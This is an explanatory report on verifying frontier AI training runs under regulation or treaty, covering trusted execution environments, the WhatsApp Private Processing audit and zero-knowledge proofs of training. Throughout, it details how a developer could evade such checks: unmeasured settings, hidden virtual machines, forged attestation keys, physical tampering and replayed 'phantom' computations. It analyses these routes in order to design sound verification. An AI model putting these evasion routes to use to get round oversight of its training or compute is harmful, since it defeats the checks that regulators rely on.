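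The hospital compares the signed reports with the approved hash and with the values that Intel and NVIDIA publish for their components. It also rejects firmware versions with known flaws. It now has Intel's assurance that a genuine processor loaded the approved software, and NVIDIA's assurance that the GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode, so it no longer has to trust Larch or the cloud company on these points.

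The hospital waits until then to release the key to its records. The key is encrypted so that only the program inside the virtual machine can use it. The hospital knows directly when it released the key and to which machine. To believe that nobody else can read the records, it has to rely on the chip makers' protections and its own review of the program, since an approved program with a coding mistake could still send the records elsewhere.

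As the job runs, the program hashes the records it reads and counts the training steps. At the end it hashes the new weights and obtains another signed report covering the hashes and the step count, which Larch writes to the ledger. The regulator can check that the reviewed program turned data with one hash into weights with another. It has the chip makers' word that this program did the counting and the reviewers' word that the program counts correctly. From the number of steps and the size of the model, it can calculate how much compute the run used.

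The ledger establishes the date, and the hospital can vouch for the records, but nobody in this chain can say what Larch trained on other machines.

An approved program can also enforce a rule, such as stopping after an agreed number of steps. The signed report at the start of the run is then evidence of how large the run can become. A developer's advance declaration, such as the notification under the EU's AI Act, is only a forecast of the run's size.

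### When the platform signs for itself

The platform in *AIBoMGen* produces a similar record without a TEE. It signs the record with a single key pair that its operator manages, so a reader can only trust the operator. To accept Larch's ledger entry, a reader has to trust the chip makers and the code reviewers instead.

To make its signed record more trustworthy, the platform doesn't let engineers log in to the machines or run their own code, which might falsify the record. An intruder who broke out of the software container around a job could still corrupt the record, and anyone who stole the signing key could forge one. Producing the signed record took about 0.4 seconds on a computer with one consumer GPU, whether the training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

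*AIBoMGen* suggests that a consumer protection agency could back such a service. This might be better for small models, since a regulator may find it easier to trust a public agency than to assess a chip's security. The arrangement is a poor fit for frontier developers because they constantly change their training code. The paper proposes adding TEEs later, partly so that engineers could run more of their own code without being able to tamper with the record.

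### Working prototypes

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to training and evaluation, using an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100. Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls. The system therefore had to address the problem that the owner could give the program one file to hash and a different one to train on.

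Their program therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training usually takes records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. The program converts each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number. It multiplies these numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Suppose three records become 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 101. The product is 105 in any order, and the remainder is 4. If the owner swaps the last record for one that becomes 8, the remainder is 19. Including the position prevents the owner from supplying record 9 when the program asks for record 4.

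The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Hashing the data this way added 24 minutes to a run of 6 hours and 41 minutes. When the dataset was small enough to load into protected memory and hash once, hashing added about three seconds. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights took about 4.3 hours, of which less than four minutes was extra. Larger models need more calculation for each record, while hashing a record always takes about 2.4 milliseconds, so hashing takes up a smaller share of the run as models grow. These figures compare one confidential machine with another and leave out the overhead of confidential mode itself.

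This is good evidence that attested training works on a single GPU. But Larch's model has about 1,600 times as many weights as that GPT-2, and the Llama fine-tuning changed only a small set of additional weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a larger run could produce a report for its share of the data, but leave the details to future work. They also assume that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, which is a strong assumption when the prover owns it.

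A training report can be linked to a testing report if both contain the hash of the same weights. A regulator can then tell that a score belongs to the model Larch trained and not to a safer one. Testing the Llama model on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions, took about eight minutes, and attestation added between 12 seconds and a minute. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety tests. The developer's weights and the auditor's questions are loaded into a TEE, so neither side has to show its material to the other. This would suit tests whose questions contain dangerous biological knowledge.

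*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) combines attestation with replay for older GPUs that lack a TEE. It concerns training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person in the data. A TEE on the processor holds the model and generates the noise, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation. The TEE then repeats a random sample of the GPU's work to check it, and the hardware report covers the program that does this checking.

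### Why companies already buy them

Supporters of TEEs argue that verification could build on a product companies already want. Gloria Z points to private AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, which promise that even the company running them can't read a user's conversations. To back this up, the app on the user's phone checks a signed report from the server before sending anything. An auditor would make much the same check. Gloria Z hopes governments could therefore add a checklist to existing systems, which should be far easier than persuading very rich companies to install something only a regulator wants.

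The hardware is also spreading. Tech Edition lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's version, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, and NVIDIA's GPUs are to help run Apple's private AI service. Other proposals for verification would require new chips, which take years to design and install. Because a TEE hides data and weights from the machine's operator, a developer could let an auditor check which program ran without revealing the secrets that make developers resist ordinary inspections.

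AI developers have their own reasons to want trusted execution environments. A company that runs its model on somebody else's servers risks having the weights stolen, and NVIDIA sells a version for AI laboratories that prevents the infrastructure provider from accessing them. *AViD Workshop 2026* also notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to show which weights produced them. That would help the company detect tampering by its own staff.

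This argument is strong for running models but weaker for training them. Chatbot users want privacy every day, but a developer training in its own data centre has no outside operator to hide from and little reason to accept a slowdown of 10 per cent or more. The workshop's report lists evidence about training, including the amount of compute, among the directions for future research. Commercial demand may therefore produce good attestation for chatbots well before anyone can attest a training run on 10,000 GPUs.

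The buyers want protection from a cloud company or a dishonest employee, who would usually have to get past locked cages and security cameras to reach the chips. Under a treaty, the opponent is the government being checked, which may own the building, the chips and the cameras.

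## Where a genuine hardware report can still mislead

A chip's signed report can be genuine and still mislead a verifier about a training run. Even if Larch's report has valid signatures and the hash of the approved program, Larch may have changed something the hash doesn't cover, or trained another model on the same chips. Someone with the right key could also sign a report for a machine that doesn't exist. More carefully written software can solve some of these problems, but others depend on who made the chip and who controls the building.

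### Settings outside the measurement

Some of the best public evidence comes from WhatsApp's private AI service, Private Processing, which is meant to summarise users' unread messages without showing them to WhatsApp's owner, Meta. In February 2025, before the launch, six consultants from the security company Trail of Bits examined the system with full access to its source code. They looked for ways that Meta's staff could defeat it. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 problems, eight of high severity.

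Two of the eight involved data that the measurement left out. The servers read some settings from a file after they had hashed their software, and an insider could have used that file to make them load malicious code. The host machine also supplied unhashed tables describing the hardware, which an insider could have used to invent devices with access to protected memory. In both cases the signed report would have looked normal. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their contents, and it includes a hash of the expected tables in the measurement.

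The system also had serious flaws in how it checked the reports. The app relied on the firmware to report which security patches it had, which compromised firmware could misreport. The app also didn't require a fresh random number, as the hospital did in the fine-tuning example, so someone who broke into one machine once could have reused its report indefinitely. And the servers that ran the AI models didn't check the GPUs' signed reports at all. Meta has fixed all three flaws.

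Of the 28 problems, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The remaining eight were minor. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits blames gaps in the implementation rather than the basic idea of a TEE, but expects other systems to repeat the same mistakes.

A similar mistake could ruin the evidence about a training run. Suppose Larch's approved program hashes its training data, but takes the list of folders to hash from a settings file that the measurement doesn't cover. Larch could remove a folder of banned virus sequences from the list and still train on those sequences. Gloria Z thinks gaps like this may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, since a cheat doesn't have to break any cryptography. Two very different models could also have the same hash if the hashing method doesn't fix the order of the weights.

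Engineers can close such gaps by hashing everything that affects the result and treating all other input as hostile. The WhatsApp audit suggests that this is achievable but laborious. However, Meta hired the auditors to find flaws, whereas a developer planning to cheat would gladly leave one open. A verifier would therefore need its own reviewers, who would have to return whenever the software changed. The WhatsApp audit took 12 engineer-weeks, and Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes weekly releases of the base system.

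Meta enters the hash of each release in an append-only ledger run by the internet company Cloudflare, and the app refuses to connect to a server whose software's hash isn't in it, so Meta can't quietly give one user a special version. But at the end of the audit, outsiders still couldn't rebuild the software from source and get the same hash. Hess and colleagues rated this as a high-severity problem that Meta had only partly fixed.

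### The missing 1 per cent

Even a complete measurement covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second one with different software. The two are isolated from each other, so the first can't detect the second, and its signed report is the same either way.

Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10¹⁹ in total. If 1 per cent of this goes to undeclared training, that is 10¹⁷ operations a second. The time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in the treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, is:

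10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

In Gloria Z's data centre, the missing 1 per cent of GPU time could be 100 GPUs that never run the approved software, or all 10,000 GPUs running something else for about 14 minutes a day. Assuming that the GPUs run at roughly the peak speed of an H100 understates the time they would need to reach the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 GPUs would take 289 days. A larger fleet makes the problem worse. Larch could reach the threshold in 29 days with 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

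The verifier could require every known chip to report regularly and investigate any that go silent. But machines often restart for innocent reasons, and 14 minutes a day might not look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest a stricter approach using secure boot, which stops a chip from running software without an approved signature. If the chip could run only software that signs a certificate for every job, Larch couldn't hide a job by withholding its certificate. The verifier would still have to identify weights and data that Larch had disguised, and the method wouldn't cover chips the verifier didn't know about.

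If a verifier could count all the operations on a chip, it wouldn't have to find the second virtual machine. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already have counters for operations and data traffic. But counters can leak a developer's data, and Meta lists performance counters among the interfaces that NVIDIA's confidential mode locks to prevent leaks. A verifier would need a counter that protects the developer's data but that the developer can't reset. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

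The verifier can also run a surprise test on a GPU by requesting a quick calculation with weights that should already be in its memory. If the GPU has to fetch the weights first, it will return the result too late. This test is probably easier with a finished model than with one in training, because training changes the weights at every step.

### Whoever holds the maker's keys

A verifier accepts a chip's report because AMD, Intel or NVIDIA certified the key that signed it. Gloria Z explains that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle sign a report with any measurement they like, without having the chip. The hash of the approved program isn't secret, so they can copy it into the report. With a chip maker's help, Larch could keep sending the verifier reports about permitted work while its real chips did something else, and these reports would look like any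 others on a ledger.

The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key, which it uses to check the chain of certificates. Meta's white paper says that defeating the checks would require collusion with its hardware suppliers and treats this as out of scope. Excluding collusion is reasonable for a messaging service, because AMD has little to gain from helping Meta read people's messages and a lot to lose if anyone finds out. It is much less reasonable for a treaty, since a government might order a chip maker to help or offer it a lot of money.

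A register of chips would make forgery harder. Meta already publishes the fingerprint of each authorised processor's certificate in a public log. Under a treaty, inspectors could record each chip's key when they see the chip, then reject reports signed with any other key. This would expose reports from machines that don't exist, but it wouldn't help if the maker had kept a copy of a real chip's key. Hess and colleagues also advise against using AMD-issued keys that several machines can share. If someone stole such a key, auditors might never find out which machine it came from.

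Another solution is a physically unclonable function, which lets each chip derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences so that the maker never has to generate one. Gloria Z thinks that without such a function, verifiers will ultimately have to trust somebody about where the keys came from. Even with one, they would still have to trust the circuit that derives the key, which the maker designed.

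Using hardware from several makers helps only if each maker's hardware can independently check the same work. Current systems often combine an AMD or Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs, but these do different jobs, so the verifier has to trust both makers and can't use one to check the other.

### When the prover owns the building

Allen and colleagues explain that TEEs protect a program mainly against other software, such as a dishonest hypervisor. When chip makers adapted TEEs for large servers, they gave up some resistance to physical attack to keep the slowdown small. Attacking a TEE is still not trivial, and Allen and colleagues think this tempts people to rely on TEEs too much.

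In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of the latest Intel and AMD TEEs. Other researchers had already shown this for older servers. According to SecurityWeek, the work also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine on the processor. A valid report is therefore weak evidence when the server's owner is willing to tamper with the hardware.

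Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) and announces no plans for a fix. AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released fixes for a different problem that also required physical access, according to its bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

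Treating physical attacks as out of scope suits customers who trust their cloud company's guards, but under a treaty the prover employs the guards.

Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta make each processor's history traceable, seal WhatsApp's servers so that tampering leaves a mark, and install switches that cut the power if someone opens the case. They also wanted outsiders to be able to check these measures eventually. By the end of the audit, Meta had started recording each machine's hardware identifiers when it joined the service, to detect later changes. These records can't reveal tampering that happened before the machine joined, and under a treaty the prover would control the register.

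### Seals, cameras and guards

Ansari argues that hardware for treaties doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. Baker and colleagues suggest putting equipment in tamper-evident enclosures and regularly inspecting a random sample of them.

Suppose Larch keeps its 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 sealed servers and tampers with 1 per cent of them. Inspecting 300 servers at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 125 altered servers, provided the inspectors recognise the tampering. If Larch tampers with only one server, the chance is 2.4 per cent. One server can't contribute much to large-scale training, but tampering with it is enough to falsify the record of a small job, such as fine-tuning a model on hospital data. Sampling therefore works better for verifying a limit on total compute than for verifying every entry in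 a ledger.

Repairs are another difficulty. At one hardware failure every half hour, Larch would need 48 repairs a day. If even half of them meant opening a sealed server, someone would have to supervise 24 repairs a day and reseal the servers. Guards the verifier trusts could do this, and tamper-evident cameras could record who approached the servers.

Guards don't need to log in to the machines, so they threaten trade secrets less than an inspector who reads the code. But a government may not want foreign guards permanently stationed in its most important data centres, and would probably insist on having its own people watch them. Seals also can't show what happened to a chip before it was sealed. For chips already in use, that could mean years of unsupervised access.

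### Open designs

It is hard to judge the security of a chip whose design is secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how researchers had to piece together the workings of NVIDIA's system from scattered sources. The only open-source component was the GPU's kernel module, which connects it to the operating system. The researchers could study that module, but they had to make educated guesses about some of the other components.

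OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks its software and protects its keys. Rival governments could each have their own experts examine such a design instead of relying on a manufacturer's description. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Competitors share encryption methods and the Linux operating system partly because all of them can inspect the code, and Gloria Z hopes the same will happen with chips.

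Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to that design. Baker and colleagues propose having experts scan finished chips and compare the layout with the design, but they say this still needs research. The comparison should be much easier for a small security chip than for a GPU with 80 billion transistors. However, putting an open root of trust inside a GPU whose design is otherwise secret would leave most of the GPU unexamined.

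Open designs will also contain mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with firmware updates, but fixing those in the silicon itself means replacing the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Purpose-built chips and their lead times

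Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are proposals for hardware designed from the start for verification. The receipts for intermediate results described earlier are one example. In the version that Ansari describes, a separate "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor, so its count of operations would include work by a second virtual machine. The proposal recommends using OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor, so that both sides can examine its design.

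Ansari's main concern is that everything depends on one processor, so anyone who defeats it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the AI chip down. Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up no more than about half a per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of the blocks, but no enclosure would protect them.

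Some versions would also block jobs that break the rules or lack a licence. Baker and colleagues warn that adversaries could abuse this power, for instance by withholding licences. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any enforcement. Another is to let the prover's own chips issue the licences while the verifier monitors them. The verifier would then learn about large jobs but could not shut down another country's data centres.

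Such chips could take years to build and install. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, they would be ready between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. These dates may be optimistic, because another assessment Ansari cites found no working prototypes. However, deployment might take less than four years if sales of AI chips keep growing, since new chips would soon make up most of the world's supply.

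Attaching separate devices to existing chips might be quicker. Baker and colleagues think this is possible for some types of network tap, although the strongest versions would need new hardware close to the chip. FlexHEGs on every chip don't look realistic for a treaty that has to work within two or three years.

Governments may also find it harder to impose new requirements if they wait. Only a few companies can currently make advanced AI chips, so governments could cover most of the supply by regulating those companies. Ansari expects this opportunity to shrink as more companies and countries learn to make the chips.

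### Why rival states may reject any single maker

Suppose China wants to verify a limit on training in American data centres. The reports come from processors and GPUs designed by AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies. If China suspects that the American government would cheat, it also has reason to suspect that the government would enlist these companies to help.

In a Chinese data centre with the same chips, American inspectors would have less reason to worry about the signing keys, but China might fear that the chips could spy on its work or shut down on command. In August 2025, NVIDIA denied that its GPUs contain backdoors or kill switches, in a statement quoted in PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). The denial may well be true, but China can't fully check it without access to the design and the finished chips.

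If each country used its own chips, American inspectors would have to trust Chinese signing keys. Gloria Z thinks that relying only on makers from one country is probably unacceptable. It might be better for two security processors, one from each side, to independently record all the work on the same AI chip. Both makers would then have to cooperate to falsify the record, although each government would still worry that the other's processor might leak its secrets. Baker and colleagues see more promise in keeping the verification hardware separate from the AI chips. Rival experts could then examine a simpler device together, and neither side would have to reveal or replace its most advanced chips.

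## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, and their need for an outside witness

A verifier who accepts a chip's signed report has to trust the chip's maker. A cryptographic proof can show that a computation is correct whatever machine did it, and can keep the data, weights and model design secret. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) sets out a design for proving facts about the largest training runs. The design still needs a device outside the developer's control, because a proof can show that recorded numbers are consistent but not that Larch's chips produced them.

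### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that it did a computation correctly, Larch first writes the computation as a long list of equations, called constraints. If the program multiplies a by b to get c, one constraint is a × b = c. The verifier doesn't know all the values, but a cryptographic protocol lets it test all the equations together with a few random checks. If even one value were wrong, the proof would almost certainly fail. Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof typically takes much less computing than repeating the original computation.

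Writing new equations for every program would take a lot of work. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) avoids this by using one set of equations for the instructions of a simple computer. The zkVM runs any program written in those instructions and produces a proof that it followed them. The auditor can read the program, but Larch can keep some of the inputs private.

A proof doesn't have to cover all of training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that shows only that the finished weights reach a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the length of the training run. But a regulator couldn't learn from it how much compute or what data Larch used.

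### Exact arithmetic and GPU arithmetic

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, which worked for networks with tens of millions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a more recent system, VeriLoRA, can prove one step of a limited form of fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. Larch's run has a million steps and a model 15 times larger. Even at 250 seconds each, proving them one after another would take about eight years.

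Besides being slow, the proof systems use different arithmetic from GPUs. They work with whole numbers below a large prime, wrapping around when they reach it, so their sums are exact. GPUs round intermediate results, so the order of addition can change the total. Older systems therefore convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove the converted computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for instance, guarantees only that training followed the rules to within a tolerance for this kind of approximation.

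A small discrepancy may be harmless when a model answers one question, but in training such differences grow from step to step. A proof about the converted numbers doesn't establish which weights the GPUs produced.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the GPU's own arithmetic instead. They would add circuits to the zkVM to split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, then use whole-number equations to check that the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. They estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition. Imitating the GPU's version of that step in ordinary zkVM code would take about 1,000 instructions.

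Rounding also rules out a well-known shortcut. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check that C = A × B without redoing the multiplication, a verifier can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes far fewer operations than multiplying A by B, and a false C almost always fails it if the arithmetic is exact. A correct C can also fail when the check uses GPU arithmetic, because the two sides round in different places.

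The auditor therefore picks entries of C at random, and the zkVM recalculates only those. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 samples miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. One of the multiplications in Llama 3.1 405B produces about 34 million entries, so sampling reduces the work about 7,300-fold. Most of the design's reduction in work comes from sampling, and the special circuits add a further factor of about 11.

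### Larch's run under the design

Before training, Larch writes a specification that covers the model's layers, the number formats, the order of additions, the random seeds and the way the work is divided among machines. It then publishes this commitment on a ledger:

Commitment = hash(hash of specification, Merkle root of dataset, Merkle root of starting weights)

The specification stays private because the public checking program, which is the same for every model, reads it as a private input. In earlier proofs of training, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), developers could hide the data and the model but had to disclose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

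The auditor next picks random examples from the committed dataset. Larch trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. Since Larch couldn't predict the examples, it can't have prepared the result in advance.

During the run, Larch's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and Larch publishes the hashes in a chain. Network taps on the cables between servers hash the messages that pass through. The auditor has meanwhile committed to a secret random seed. Once a stretch of the chain is final, the auditor signs it and reveals the seed, which determines the steps and values Larch must prove.

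Suppose a tiny model has its first layer on server 1 and its second on server 2, and the auditor challenges one output of the first layer. Larch reruns the step and gives the zkVM that output's inputs (2 and 3) and weights (4 and 5). The zkVM checks that these numbers match Larch's hashes, calculates 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23, and checks that 23 matches the hashed output. The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 23 unchanged. Finally, the zkVM uses the tap's hash to check that 23 appears at the right place in the message from server 1 to server 2. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds, and never sees the weights or the data.

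The tap uses SHA-256, which hardware can compute fast enough to keep up with network traffic. Checking SHA-256 inside a proof takes a lot of computation, so Larch would use a different hash function, Poseidon, for the GPUs' hashes. Each Poseidon check takes roughly a hundredth of the computation.

Larch can also commit to a limit in advance, such as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each proof then includes a running total:

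Total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The specification, which the auditor doesn't have to see, determines the number of operations in each step. The proof is valid only if the total is within the limit. Each of Larch's steps uses 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so after its million declared steps it could do about 111,000 more before reaching the limit. The proof would be a big improvement on a self-reported compute figure, provided that Larch's chips did the computation in the record and nothing else.

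### Consistent hashes for work that never happened

Without the tap, Larch would produce every hash in the record. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that Larch could then fabricate consistent commitments for "phantom computations".

This would help Larch with the trick described earlier, in which it does a permitted run once and claims to have done it twice. It keeps the hashes and checkpoints from last year's run and declares the same run again this year, while 10,000 of its chips secretly train a different model. A few other servers publish last year's hashes again, one step at a time. When the auditor challenges a step, those servers redo just that step and prove it. Their arithmetic is correct, so the proofs are valid, although the declared run isn't taking place.

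The auditor's random examples at the start make this harder, because they lead to weights that last year's run never contained. Larch would need one false step to get from the new start to the old record. But an auditor who samples 1,000 of the million steps has only a 0.1 per cent chance of picking that one. The auditor could always check the first few steps, but Larch could carry those out honestly and put the false step later.

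More proofs of the same kind would catch more arithmetic errors, but they would still rely on numbers that Larch supplied. The auditor needs evidence from outside Larch that the computation is happening on these machines now.

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study computations that depend on answers from an outside source, such as a human judge or a physical experiment. Using an idealised model of hash functions, they show that not all such computations can have zero-knowledge proofs, even if the prover and verifier may work much longer than the computation itself takes. If the source signs its answers, however, every such computation has a zero-knowledge proof that is efficient to make and to check. The theorem isn't about training runs, but a tap that signs its hashes would be such a source, though the verifier would still have to trust the tap.

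### What traffic between servers reveals

Servers training a large model have to exchange intermediate results at every step. If Larch merely republishes old hashes, the tap records no matching messages. If the servers are training another model, the tap records that model's messages, whose hashes won't match Larch's record either.

A tap can also expose undeclared steps, which replaying transcripts cannot do. If Larch declared a million steps but the servers exchanged a full round of updates 1.2 million times, the auditor can see the discrepancy by comparing the two numbers, without any cryptographic proof.

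Larch might try to defeat the tap by replaying last year's messages over the cables. The servers in a modern training cluster exchange several hundred gigabytes a second. At 300 gigabytes a second, the messages from a 52-day run would fill about 1.3 million terabytes, so storing them would be a large project. Replaying them would also use the network capacity that a secret run would need, but the GPUs would be free for any work that fits inside one server.

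The tap can't observe that work, because GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, not the network cables. Eight GPUs as fast as Larch's can do about 10²³ FLOP in a year. This is a tenth of the strict 10²⁴ threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, but enough for fine-tuning and small experiments. Larch's run uses 1,250 such servers. More work can go unobserved as NVLink connects more GPUs. A rack of 72 could do about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in a year even at the speed of Larch's chips, and newer GPUs are faster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest hashing NVLink traffic inside a TEE on the GPUs, but say that NVIDIA's current version lacks the interface and speed to do so.

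Matching the traffic to the record is also an unsolved engineering problem. NVIDIA's communication library arranges the numbers in a message differently depending on its settings. Some messages contain partly completed sums instead of values from Larch's record. An auditor would need a fixed, documented format, either from NVIDIA or from a modified version of the library.

As a quicker option, Larch could use programmable network cards that hash the traffic and sign a report of their own firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this weaker than a tap owned by the auditor, because the auditor has to trust the card's maker. In their security analysis, they still assume that nobody has compromised the separate tap and that its operator isn't colluding with the developer.

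### Measured and projected costs

All of this depends on determinism, meaning that an honest rerun produces exactly the same bits as the original run. Enforcing determinism slows the GPUs down, as it does in exact replay, and is the largest source of overhead in the design.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic calculations | 1.6–8.2% of training cost | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
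| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for optimised software |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | 81 TB, under 0.1% | Calculated for 405 billion weights at two bytes each |
| Total for the developer | About 2–10% | Projected for a model with 405 billion weights |
| Proving the sampled steps | About 0.33% | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

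The range for determinism depends on the length of the training texts. Determinism made each step take 1.6 per cent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent longer with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent longer with 8,192. Developers also train on much longer texts, as Meta did for part of Llama 3.1's training, so the slowdown could exceed this range.

The eight GPUs were also in a single server and divided the work in a way that is fairly easy to make deterministic. Larger runs often split each layer's calculations among the GPUs in a server, which then have to exchange their results. For large messages of this kind, the deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. They think this could make each step take 6 to 10 per cent longer, or much less if the GPUs can calculate while they wait, but nobody has tested this estimate on a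 full training run. The researchers propose writing special software for these exchanges, which seems feasible because the layout of the GPUs is fixed.

The hashing figure is also a target. A simpler hashing program slows training by 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, which would bring the total slowdown to between 3 and 12 per cent. Larch's 52-day run would then take about two to six days longer. This is close to the slowdown from NVIDIA's confidential mode on a single server.

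The 81 terabytes would cost little to store, but they cover only 100 steps, or seven and a half minutes of training at Larch's pace of about 4.5 seconds per step. To answer a challenge after deleting those snapshots, Larch would have to replay the run from an older checkpoint and arrive at exactly the same bits. The auditor could instead challenge each stretch of the run before Larch deletes its snapshots, and treat a missing answer as a violation. The 81 terabytes also leave out the training program's running averages. With those included, at the 12 bytes per weight used earlier, 100 snapshots of the 405-billion-weight model would take about 490 terabytes.

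The projected cost of proving a complete step looks too low. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Their illustrative audit of a $100 million run includes ten such proofs and costs $326,000 in total. But they assume 2,048 tokens, and each of Larch's steps uses 15 million. The update to each weight adds up contributions from every token, so proving a full Larch step would cost roughly 200 times as much on their other assumptions. The auditor could avoid most of this cost by checking random parts of each batch.

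An audit that checks only total compute could be much cheaper. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost at $15,000 to $25,000, because a developer hiding a lot of compute has to use a larger model, more data or more steps, and each leaves obvious discrepancies. If Larch trained on ten times the declared data, for example, nine tenths of its steps would use undeclared examples, and two random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of those steps. Random checks would be far less likely to find a few banned files among millions.

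Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that, before this design, the prevailing estimate was that training with zero-knowledge proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation. At that rate, Larch's 52-day run would take about 71,000 years on the same chips. Comparing this estimate with the 2 to 10 per cent figure is a little misleading, because the estimate is for proving everything, while the 2 to 10 per cent is for keeping a record and proving samples.

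The 36 months would end in mid-2029, at least three years before the purpose-built chips discussed earlier. But nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The researchers' first target is a model with a million weights, and they say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The 36-month estimate therefore assumes that the research succeeds.

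### Runs the design doesn't cover

The base design covers only pretraining runs in a single data centre, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Larch's model fits this description, but many frontier models don't. A mixture-of-experts model selects which weights process each token, so the specification can't fix the calculations in advance. Larch would have to record each selection and prove that it was correct. The selections also change which messages pass between the servers, which would make it harder to match the tap's hashes to the record.

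Reinforcement learning is outside the design because the model generates its own training data. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds, so that the developer can reproduce each answer and prove where it came from. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right. If another model judges the answers, the auditor also needs evidence about how the developer trained that model.

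Verifying a run spread over several data centres requires taps on links that different companies or governments may control, and the auditor has to combine the records from those taps. This matters for a treaty because a developer could evade the design by splitting its run between two buildings.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe these extensions as additions that would not require a redesign. They chose dense pretraining partly because later versions of a model start from pretrained weights, so proofs about fine-tuning are of little use if nobody can verify the original run. That is a sensible place for research to start, but a regulator who required proofs of training before the extensions were ready would in effect limit which kinds of model developers could train.

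Honest developers could also fail the checks because of hardware errors. GPUs occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Larch's run of 12.5 million GPU-hours would contain between 125 and 1,250 such errors. An auditor who treated each one as fraud would accuse honest developers, but an auditor who tolerated them might let a dishonest developer pass off false results as hardware errors.

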